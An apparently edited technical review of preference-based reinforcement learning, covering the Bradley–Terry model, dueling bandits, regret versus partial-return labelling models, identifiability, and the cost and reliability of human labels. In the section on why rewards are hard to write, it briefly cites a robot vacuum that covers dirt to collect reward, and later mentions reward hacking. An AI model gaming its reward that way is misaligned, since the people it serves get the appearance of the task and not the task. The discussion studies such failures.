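# Learning Sequential Decision Policies from Preferences Instead of Rewards

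## Sequential decisions with comparisons in place of rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to act well over many steps. In its standard form, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action and tries to make the total as large as it can. Preference-based reinforcement learning also involves many steps, but it replaces rewards with comparisons. A person or a program compares two actions, or two whole courses of behaviour, and picks the better one. The agent has to learn how to act from these choices.

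### States, actions and returns

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) includes a toy problem that illustrates the basic terms. A simulated robot starts in the lower left corner of a 4×4 grid and must reach the upper right corner and stay there. The *state* is the square the robot is on, and an *action* is a move in one of four directions. The *transition* rule gives the next state from the current state and action. In most tasks this rule is a probability distribution over next states, but here it involves no chance, and a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is. Each episode lasts 16 steps, which is the *horizon*, H.

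A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. There are 4¹⁶, or roughly 4.3 billion, policies that always make the same move in the same square, and these alone are only some of the possible policies. Running a policy for one episode produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory, such as steps 3 to 7.

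Suppose now that a designer does write a reward for the grid: 1 for every step that ends in the goal square, 0 for every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. The shortest route takes six moves, so a robot that follows it and then stays put earns 1 on each of steps 6 to 16, a return of 11. A robot that first bumps into the left wall arrives one step later and gets 10. (Many authors also discount, i.e. shrink rewards that come later by a constant factor per step. Tasks without an end need this; a fixed horizon makes it optional.)

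The remaining terms concern expectations. The *value* V of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state to the end of the episode. The *action value* Q is the same expectation when the agent takes one given action first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

When the policy is the best possible one, A is the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for any best action and negative for the others. In the robot's starting square, with all 16 steps to go, V is 11. Moving up or right keeps the robot on a shortest route, so both actions have an optimal advantage of 0. Moving left or down wastes a step against a wall, so those actions have −1. After the robot moves up, moving back down wastes two steps and has an optimal advantage of −2. With a finite horizon, these numbers also depend on how many steps are left.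 If the robot is six squares from the goal with five steps left, it can't reach the goal in time, so every action has a value of 0 and an optimal advantage of 0.

### Why rewards are hard to write

The grid's reward takes one line to write, but few real tasks have a reward that is so easy to specify. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give four reasons in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, a reward usually has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and designers struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the standard algorithms, so designers pick an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when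 a task has several objectives, designers must decide how much of one to trade for another without knowing the right ratio.

In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues studied a case with most of these problems. They used a simulation of chemotherapy due to Zhao and colleagues, in which the state consists of tumour size and toxicity, and the action is a monthly dose over six months. The original reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the death of the patient, and its designers had noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. The rule prefers a course that the patient survives to one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one course is at least as good as the other if it is no worse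 on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If each is worse on one measure, the rule does not rank them. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate on 200 new ones than random dosing or any of four constant doses. The rule is less arbitrary than the scores, but it still depends on a judgement about which measurements count, and no physician took part.

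Comparisons require people to rank options, but not to say how much better one is than another. In another example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a corner in football is worse than a goal and better than a throw-in. Most people who could not agree on a number for each would still agree on that order. But comparisons give the learner less information than rewards do. A comparison has no zero point, so the winner of a pair may still be terrible, and some pairs may have no winner.

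### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close. A learner therefore needs some assumption about how often the better option wins. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option i a positive strength pᵢ and sets

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

With scores uᵢ = log pᵢ, the same formula becomes the logistic function of a difference:

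P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73; a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. If the scores in the grid task are returns, a Bradley–Terry judge who compares the direct route (11) with the route that starts by hitting the wall (10) picks the direct one 73% of the time. The same judge errs about once in 60,000 comparisons between the direct route and one where the robot never arrives.

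The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and no number of comparisons can recover the missing constant. Multiplying the scores does change how often the judge errs. If the designer had set the reward in the goal square to 10 per step instead of 1, the gap between the two routes would be 10 and the judge would almost never err. The scale of the scores thus represents how reliable the judge is. Longer stretches of behaviour are commonly scored by adding up the rewards of their steps. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025), for instance, defines the score of a segment as the discounted sum of the rewards that a fitted function assigns to its steps.

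The Bradley–Terry model is much older than reinforcement learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that Ernst Zermelo documented it in 1928 in work on chess, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. I. J. Good argued for it in 1955 by assuming that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A should beat C at about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. If that rule holds for all triples, and a single number can summarise each option's strength, the Bradley–Terry model follows. Its main rival, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic curve, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data almost equally well.

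The choice of curve arguably matters less than the assumption, shared by both models, that each option has a single score. Because of this assumption, neither model can represent a population that mostly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that such cycles are possible in comparison data. When they occur, "best option" needs a new definition.

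### Kinds of label and ways of collecting them

A *per-step preference* is a label that records which of two actions is better in one state, and a *trajectory preference* is a label that records which of two whole trajectories is better. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on transformers that adapt to a new task from comparisons, calls learning from the first I-PRL (I for "immediate") and learning from the second T-PRL. In the paper's per-step format, an episode of H steps has H labels, one for each state (sixteen in the grid). In its trajectory format, two such episodes share a single label.

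Chess players have long made both sorts of judgement when annotating games. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that annotators mark individual moves from "??" (a blunder) to "!!" (excellent), and separately mark positions from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. A mark on a position reflects all the moves that led to it, while a mark on a move concerns what can follow from it. A move may therefore be excellent because it is the only one that prevents immediate defeat, yet still leave the player in a bad position.

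The type of comparison also affects how hard the expert's and the algorithm's tasks are. Wirth and colleagues argue that an expert must foresee the long-term consequences of two actions to compare them properly, but that the algorithm's task is then fairly simple because it only has to select the preferred action in each state. Whole trajectories are easier for the expert to judge because the outcome is visible, but the algorithm must then work out which of the many steps led to the preference, which is the *temporal credit assignment* problem.

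Learning may also be offline or online. An *offline* learner has only a fixed set of trajectories and labels. Its success depends heavily on the *behaviour policy*, which is the policy that collected the data, and on *coverage*, which is how well the data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If no recorded robot ever entered the top row of the grid, the labels give no direct information about what to do there. An *online* learner repeatedly acts, submits new pairs for judgement and updates its policy. It can fill gaps in its data, but it needs a judge to remain available and must also decide which pairs are worth judging.

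### What "reward-free" means

Dong and colleagues use "reward-free" to mean that the learner never observes a numerical reward, either in training or afterwards. A reward may well exist and be used where the learner can't see it. In the usual experiment, a program computes the hidden returns of two trajectories, say 11 and 10, converts the difference into a 0.73 probability that the first one wins, draws the winner at random with that probability, and gives the learner only the result. These results are called *synthetic preferences*. The experimenters later use the same hidden reward to measure how well the learner did.

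A reward-free method may still use other kinds of help. One method that Dong and colleagues test uses no rewards but trains on labels that give the optimal action in selected states, and anyone who can supply those labels has, for practical purposes, already solved the training tasks. They also propose methods that don't need such labels. A learner may also fit its own reward function to the comparisons and remain reward-free in this sense, because the reward values are its own estimates. A good result under these conditions shows that comparisons with a known pattern of errors were enough to learn from. Whether people would supply comparisons of that quality has to be tested separately.

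### From dueling bandits to preference-based reinforcement learning

The simplest version of the problem has no states. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and observes a noisy payoff. In 2009 Yue, Broder and colleagues replaced the payoff with a comparison in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. In their *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two options each round and observes only which one wins. Their leading example was a search engine choosing among K ranking functions. It can interleave the results of two of them on one page and treat the user's clicks as a vote, even though clicks don't measure how satisfied the user is. The learner's *regret* is the probability that the best option would beat a chosen option, minus one half, summed over both chosen options and all rounds. If the best option beats one of the chosen pair 70% of the time and the other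 60%, the round adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the regret. Comparing the best option with itself adds no regret but gives no information, so the learner has to explore before it commits. The algorithm of Yue and colleagues keeps a current champion, compares it with all remaining rivals in turn, discards rivals that clearly lose, and replaces the champion with any rival that clearly wins. Over T rounds its expected regret grows in proportion to (K/ε) log T, where ε is the margin above one half by which the best option beats the second best, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes a consistent ordering of the options, which Bradley–Terry judges satisfy.

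In a dueling bandit, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation. Two groups presented methods for learning from comparisons in tasks where it does, both at the same European conference in 2011. Akrour and colleagues intended theirs for swarms of small robots, for which accurate simulators are lacking and an expert can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the right behaviour. Their robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot fits a scoring function to the rankings and uses it to search for the next policy to show. In a maze, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly. The "expert" was a program that favoured whichever policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner. In the 4×4 grid, the method did less well than a search for novel behaviour, which found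 an optimal policy by about the 20th demonstration, about ten demonstrations before the preference learner did. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) refined the choice of what to show the expert, and about two dozen rankings then sufficed for a competent policy on two standard test problems, one of them the simulated cancer treatment.

The second group first reported its work in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011), which grew into the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues. This group ranked actions within a state, whereas Akrour and colleagues ranked whole policies. Their algorithm tries each action in a sampled state, follows the current policy to the end of the episode, and derives preferences between the actions by comparing the resulting trajectories. In the chemotherapy study, it did this ten times for each pair of doses and kept a preference only if one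 dose led to the better trajectory significantly more often. A ranking model trained on these preferences then became the next policy.

Wirth and colleagues surveyed such methods in 2017. They restated the task as a decision process in which a probability distribution over preferences replaces the reward, and sorted the algorithms by what each one learns from the labels: a policy directly, a model that predicts which option the expert would prefer, or a numerical utility that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise. Christiano and colleagues took the last approach that same year, using deep neural networks. Wirth and colleagues also criticised most publications in the field for not stating the assumptions their algorithms relied on.

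## What a preference label measures: reward, return or advantage

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability, but it does not specify what the judge is scoring. Two judges with the same goal can give opposite labels if one scores the reward collected so far and the other scores the quality of the decision.

Suppose an agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 1 now and 0 later, or action B, which gives 0 now and 5 later. A labeller who judges immediate reward sees a difference of 1 in favour of A and picks A with probability 0.73. A labeller who judges optimal advantage compares each action's total reward with the best available total, which is 5. B's optimal advantage is therefore 0 and A's is 1 − 5 = −4. The difference of 4 favours B, so this labeller picks B with probability 0.98.

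A learner that simply takes the preferred action in each state does well with the advantage labels and loses 4 with the reward labels. The advantage labels already contain the result of planning, a division of labour between expert and algorithm that Wirth and colleagues described. With labels about immediate reward, the learner has to do the planning itself. When a program generates per-step labels, as in the in-context experiments of Dong and colleagues, the choice of score therefore determines how much planning is left to the learner.

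### Four scores a judge might compare

The same ambiguity affects longer stretches of behaviour. Let a segment pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_L, with actions a₀, …, a_(L−1), and let S be the judge's score for it. The probability that the judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is logistic(S₁ − S₂), and the models differ only in how they define S.

Most researchers model preferences with *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Christiano and colleagues popularized this choice in 2017. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed *regret* instead. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), how far the action falls short of the best one, where the star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. This is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so a judge who dislikes regret scores a segment by adding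 up its optimal advantages. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studied *bootstrapped return*, the partial return plus the judge's own estimate V of the return that will follow the last state.

Three segments from the 4×4 grid show how the scores differ. Each covers the first three steps of a 16-step episode, and every step that ends in the goal square pays 1. The first robot starts in the lower left corner and makes three moves towards the goal. The second starts in the same corner and walks into the wall three times. The third starts in the goal square and stays there. The bootstrapped scores use the correct value of the final state.

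| Score | Formula for S | Approaches goal | Hits wall | Stays in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | r(s₀, a₀), first step only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Regret, sign reversed | Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_L) | 11 | 8 | 16 |

A judge who compares partial return prefers a robot approaching the goal over one hitting the wall with probability 0.5, because neither has received any reward yet. Judges who compare regret or bootstrapped return prefer the approaching robot with probability 0.95. When the alternative is a robot that starts in the goal and stays there, the regret judge is indifferent, because neither robot made a mistake. The other two judges prefer the robot that stays, even though it started in the goal by luck.

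Ties like the one between approaching and hitting the wall are common when the reward arrives only at the end. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted 5,000 samples from a simulated robot picking objects out of a bin. The reward came mainly on completion, whereas regret was spread over all the steps. Partial return can also favour the wrong segment. Knox and colleagues describe one car that speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far.

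When transitions involve no chance, regret has a second form. Q*(s, a) is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, so the values of the intermediate states cancel:

regret = V*(s₀) − [Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(s_L)]

Regret in this form is the value available at the start minus both the reward the agent collected and the reward it can still collect. If the judge's V is correct, regret and bootstrapped return rank two segments with the same starting state identically.

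Chance separates the two. Take a lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in a thousand. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. A judge of partial or bootstrapped return will nonetheless rank a winning purchase far above not playing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat this outcome-based judgement as a separate model, the *change in expected return*. It applies the formula above, with its sign reversed, even when luck played a part. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

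### Which score people's labels follow

Knox and colleagues compared partial return and regret as models of human preferences, using online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van on a 10×10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each move lost it 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, each coin earned it 1, and each roadblock lost it 1. The subjects learned these amounts as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of route segments. The researchers discarded subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

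The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss on held-out labels, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to people's actual answers. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for a subject's answer. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers reliably. In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return constant, labels still varied with the change in the state's value from the start of a segment to its end, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

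The better fit also helped learning when labels were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the human data into training sets of different sizes, fitted a reward to each, and computed the best policy for that reward. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 labels or more, both models always did. The researchers had included some of the labelled pairs only to help the partial return model, which had produced policies worse than random driving without them.

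The subjects knew the reward, so the study measured how people turn a known goal into a preference. It used a single task that involved no chance. In such a task, regret and change in expected return are the same quantity, so the study can't show whether people were judging decisions or prospects. It does give good reason to doubt synthetic labels computed from the partial returns of short segments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids such labels by simulating comparisons of whole trajectories. Partial return and regret give identical preference probabilities if the two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance.

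### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even a judge who follows a known preference model perfectly may not reveal the whole reward. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited labels, covering every pair of segments of a given length, always determine which policies are optimal. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the segments with the least regret together contain every optimal action. The partial return model has no such guarantee, although some of the information it loses doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

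For example, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change any comparison between segments of equal length. In the 16-step grid this is harmless, because adding 5 per step adds 80 to every trajectory. But it can change the best policy when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose the reward is -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal that ends the episode. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Partial-return labels fit both rewards equally well. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments, and they suspect that it partly explains why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

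The scale of the rewards is less of a problem. A learner that knows how noisy the judge is can infer the scale from how often the judge makes errors. If the noise is unknown, the learner can't distinguish a careful judge with small rewards from a careless one with large rewards. The optimal policies are the same either way, so a learner that only needs a policy can set the scale arbitrarily.

If a judge compares partial returns and never errs, the labels don't reveal the relative sizes of rewards. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the labels can't be used to tell which action is better. A noisy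 judge's errors do reveal the difference, but they are rare. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. So even when rewards are identifiable from infinite data, a realistic number of labels may be too few to estimate them.

One-step comparisons of reward also leave out the discount factor. In the opening example, B is the better action if later rewards count in full. If the discount factor is 0.1 and the 5 arrives one step later, B is worth only 0.5 and A is better. The judge who compares immediate rewards prefers A with probability 0.73 in both cases.

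Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such gaps matter. Ambiguity among rewards that fit the data equally well is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. *Potential shaping*, for example, passes this test when the goal is to find an optimal policy. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. This adds reward for reaching promising states and subtracts it for leaving them. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for the term for the starting state. Trajectories with a common start therefore keep their differences in return, so comparisons between them cannot detect the change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never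 alters the optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a change to the reward merely shifts and stretches returns exactly when it consists of potential shaping, positive scaling or both.

These results assume a single scale of value. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge weigh several objectives, such as speed and safety, and label a pair "incomparable" when each option is better on a different objective. In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons still determine the sum of the objectives up to a constant. With two objectives, comparisons also determine how the objectives conflict, but not the scale of the conflict or which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit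 the same labels. This ambiguity does not affect which policy is best for the sum, but it may affect a designer who later wants to choose another trade-off.

### Using an advantage as a reward

Most algorithms that fit a reward to segment comparisons assume that labels follow partial return, but people's labels seem to follow regret more closely. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the labels come from regret, the function g that these algorithms fit approximates the optimal advantage A*. This is because the partial-return and regret models both sum a function over the steps of a segment and are fitted the same way. The algorithm then passes g to a reinforcement learner, which maximises its sum as if it were a reward.

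With an exact A*, the mistake does not change which policies are optimal. The optimal advantage is never positive, so no policy can total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 by always taking a best action. In the opening example, the learner sees −4 for A and 0 for B, so it picks B. The discount factor no longer matters because the best future is worth 0 under any discount. Learning also becomes easier because each step's "reward" already reflects its long-term consequences. A* is the original reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over the possible next states. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, the standard Q-learning algorithm needed less experience with a fitted advantage than with the true reward.

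However, a fitted advantage has errors, and with them the constant-shift problem returns. Labels do not fix the overall level of g, so its highest value in a state may be above or below 0. The damage depends on loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If the values of g around some loop add up to more than 0, the learner can repeat that loop forever and will avoid ending the episode. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the learner will try to end the episode even where the best policy would continue.

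Knox and colleagues compared this misuse with simply taking the action with the highest g in each state. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted the better approach in 73 of those. A partial remedy is to extend segments past the end of an episode with steps in which the agent stays where it is and earns 0. Comparisons with these steps pull the highest g in each state towards 0, though not all the way. The 2023 paper recommends acting directly on the advantage when the labels are known to come from regret. Contrastive preference learning builds this idea into the training of the policy.

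Knox and colleagues use the same reasoning to reinterpret the fine-tuning of chatbots. Developers fit a score to comparisons of single replies, then train the model to maximise each reply's score without counting later turns of the conversation. The partial-return model does not explain why later turns should be ignored. If labellers judge by regret, the score is an advantage that already accounts for those turns, and the same procedure is sound. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends regret to comparisons of intermediate reasoning steps, which it describes as difficult to justify by reward maximisation alone. The reinterpretation does not establish whether labellers actually think ahead about the conversation, which is an empirical question.

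Treating reward labels as advantages is more dangerous than treating regret labels as rewards, which usually still leads to good behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy construct a task with a good state and a bad state. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, moving from it to the bad state gives zero, and every action in the bad state gives −1. A labeller who compares immediate rewards will prefer moving to staying. A learner that treats those labels as advantages will therefore leave the good state whenever it is there, and receive −1 on the next step.

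### Judges who do not know the best policy

The regret model's main weakness is that optimal advantages depend on the optimal policy, which the judge may not know. If people could always recognise optimal behaviour, there would often be less need to train an agent. Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that assuming the judge knows the optimal policy becomes less plausible as the judge's expertise declines. As a partial answer, they designed the delivery task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. Regret still predicted the labels better than partial return. This shows that the model can still be useful when judges don't fully know the optimal policy, at least in a small grid whose rules they have just learned.

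Marklund and Van Roy object that false beliefs do more than add noise, because a learner can mistake them for goals. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers a robot that heads for the left edge. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes that the person knows it too, can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

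With bootstrapped return, the learner fits a reward r and a value estimate V, and the judge's mistaken optimism about the left edge is captured in V rather than in r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if the judge's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, then in any pair (r, V) that reproduces the preferences between segments, r ranks long-run prospects correctly. They tested the idea on a 5×5 grid with two simulated judges who shared a goal, only one of whom believed that the grid wraps around. The learner recovered the shared reward from either judge's labels, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the compared segments ended in the same state, because the V terms then cancel.

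That is a lot of labels for 25 squares, even though the judges followed the model exactly. The method also depends on people scoring segments by bootstrapped return. If they judge by regret and hold false beliefs, none of the three segment models recovers the right reward, according to Marklund and Van Roy's own analysis.

A less demanding assumption is that judges predict only how the agent they are watching will continue. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) scores a segment by its discounted rewards before the last step plus a noisy estimate of Q for that step, using the Q of the current policy rather than the optimal one. The label then depends on the agent's competence. Suppose that, after action B in the opening example, the agent collects the later 5 only one time in ten. B is now worth 0.5 on average, and the judge prefers A with probability 0.62. Once the agent learns to collect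 the 5 reliably, the preference reverses. Old labels can therefore become outdated as the agent improves, and the paper's algorithm collects new comparisons each time it updates the policy that generates the segments.

Cho and colleagues find a related problem for the learner. Optimal advantage scores every segment as though an optimal agent would take over afterwards, whichever policy produced the data. If a weak policy does badly from a good state, the learner may attribute the result to chance and misjudge the state. They instead score a step as Q^π(s, a) − V*(s), which keeps the optimal value as the benchmark but uses the action value of the behaviour policy π. This requires a record of which policy produced each segment. It corrects how the learner interprets the data, but a judge who follows the model still needs some idea of the best achievable result.

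### Teaching people to follow a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence how people give preferences so that their labels would fit a chosen model, instead of looking for a model that fits people. They used the delivery task again and tested whether three kinds of intervention brought labels closer to partial return or to regret, without changing the reward the subjects had learned.

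The most direct intervention showed subjects each segment's partial return or regret beside the segment. The subjects were not told to use the number, but both displays shifted their labels significantly towards the corresponding model, in groups of 39 and 43 people compared with 42 controls. Rewards fitted to the shifted labels also led to near-optimal driving more often at nearly every training-set size. A designer who could compute these numbers would already have the reward, so the experiment shows only that people's labels can be influenced.

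Training labelers is more practical. The researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate either regret or partial return, then had them label without seeing the score. Each group's labels moved significantly closer to the model that group had learned. The regret labels led to better learned rewards than the control group's labels, but the partial-return labels led to worse ones. The researchers attribute the worse result to the identifiability problems of partial return, which discards information the learner needs even when labels follow it closely.

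New groups received the same training and then labelled a different task, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. People trained on partial return still followed it more closely than controls did, but those trained on regret showed no significant shift. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them out. However, untrained people already followed regret more closely than the partial-return group followed partial return after training. It may be easier to judge a decision by intuition than to calculate its regret.

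The simplest intervention changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to elicit preferences based on change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

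## People, programs and AI models as sources of labels

Preference-based learning is meant to let people teach an agent without writing a reward, but most researchers test their algorithms on labels from a program. A program labels each comparison instantly and for free, while a person takes several seconds and sometimes gets it wrong. AI models, a newer source, cost less than people and can work from a description of the goal. The three sources make different kinds of mistakes, so a result obtained with one may not hold for another.

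### What a human comparison costs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and asked them to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips. The clips were 1 to 2 seconds long and showed simulated robots or Atari games. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

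Raters spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly linearly with clip length, and Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this held. Single frames would have saved little time per comparison, and tests with synthetic labels showed that the learner would have needed many more comparisons. Long items take more human time per comparison. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who used rankings of whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time.

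In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) timed people comparing videos of whole trajectories, in which a simulated robot arm moved a can from a table to a bin. Twenty-one people using a plain side-by-side display took 1,350 seconds on average to label 115 pairs, or about 12 seconds a pair. In an earlier study by the same group, 12 people took about 26 seconds a pair, but they judged only 36 pairs each, and labellers get faster with practice. These figures don't give a labelling time per second of video, because the tasks differ and Christiano and colleagues published no times for their longer clips.

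A clip can also be too short to judge. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked people to rate clips rather than compare them, and found that 50 steps were too few to assess behaviour adequately. The researchers set a limit of 200 steps, since much longer clips tend to be harder for the learning algorithm. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, suggests letting labellers adjust the length.

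There seems to be no good measurement of whether people find it easier or harder to compare two actions in one state than two clips. Christiano and colleagues' comparisons of single frames come closest, but a frame shows a situation, not a choice between actions. Wirth and colleagues argued that judging actions is harder because the expert must foresee their consequences. *Tell me why* (2024) proposes that labellers also mark which parts of a trajectory are better or worse. It acknowledges that this takes more mental effort than picking a winner, but includes no human study. The number of labels also matters. At 3 seconds per label, labelling every step of a 100-step episode would take 5 minutes, while Lyu's labellers spent 12 seconds on a pair of whole trajectories.

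### How often people err or disagree

Lyu and colleagues showed each labeller 10 pairs a second time without telling them. People with the plain display repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time. If a labeller has a usual answer to each pair and gives it with the same probability on every viewing, independently of the last, this means they gave their usual answer about 88% of the time, since 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79.

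Real lapses are probably less regular than that, because people revise their standards as they go. One participant in the earlier study treated knocking a can over as a serious failure, because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again. He changed his priorities after seeing a robot push a can down and grab it. Others overlooked details or grew tired. A second group of 21 labellers used a display that highlighted unusual features and collisions, and prompted them to take a break when their answers became inconsistent. They were 89% consistent and took about 16 seconds per pair. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt, so a labeller's confidence is a poor guide to consistency.

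Errors are more common when the options are close. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, had people compare segments of simulated robot behaviour after reading an instruction such as to run as fast as possible. People chose the segment with the higher hidden return less often as the difference in return got smaller.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges err more often on close pairs and almost never when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic for people, who sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is clear. When fitting the reward, they therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the worse option wins at least 5% of the time. They chose the 10% figure without measuring it.

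The largest of these studies is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). A simulated two-legged walker had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the researchers used the most common answer as the label. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.1 at the start of training, when the walker moved almost at random. By the last round of labelling it had risen to 0.45, which is only moderate agreement.

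A single error rate for people is hard to defend. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites 5% to 38% as a realistic range of error rates, and a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers. The range comes from research on language models, where people compare pieces of text, so it is at best a rough guide to how often people misjudge robot videos.

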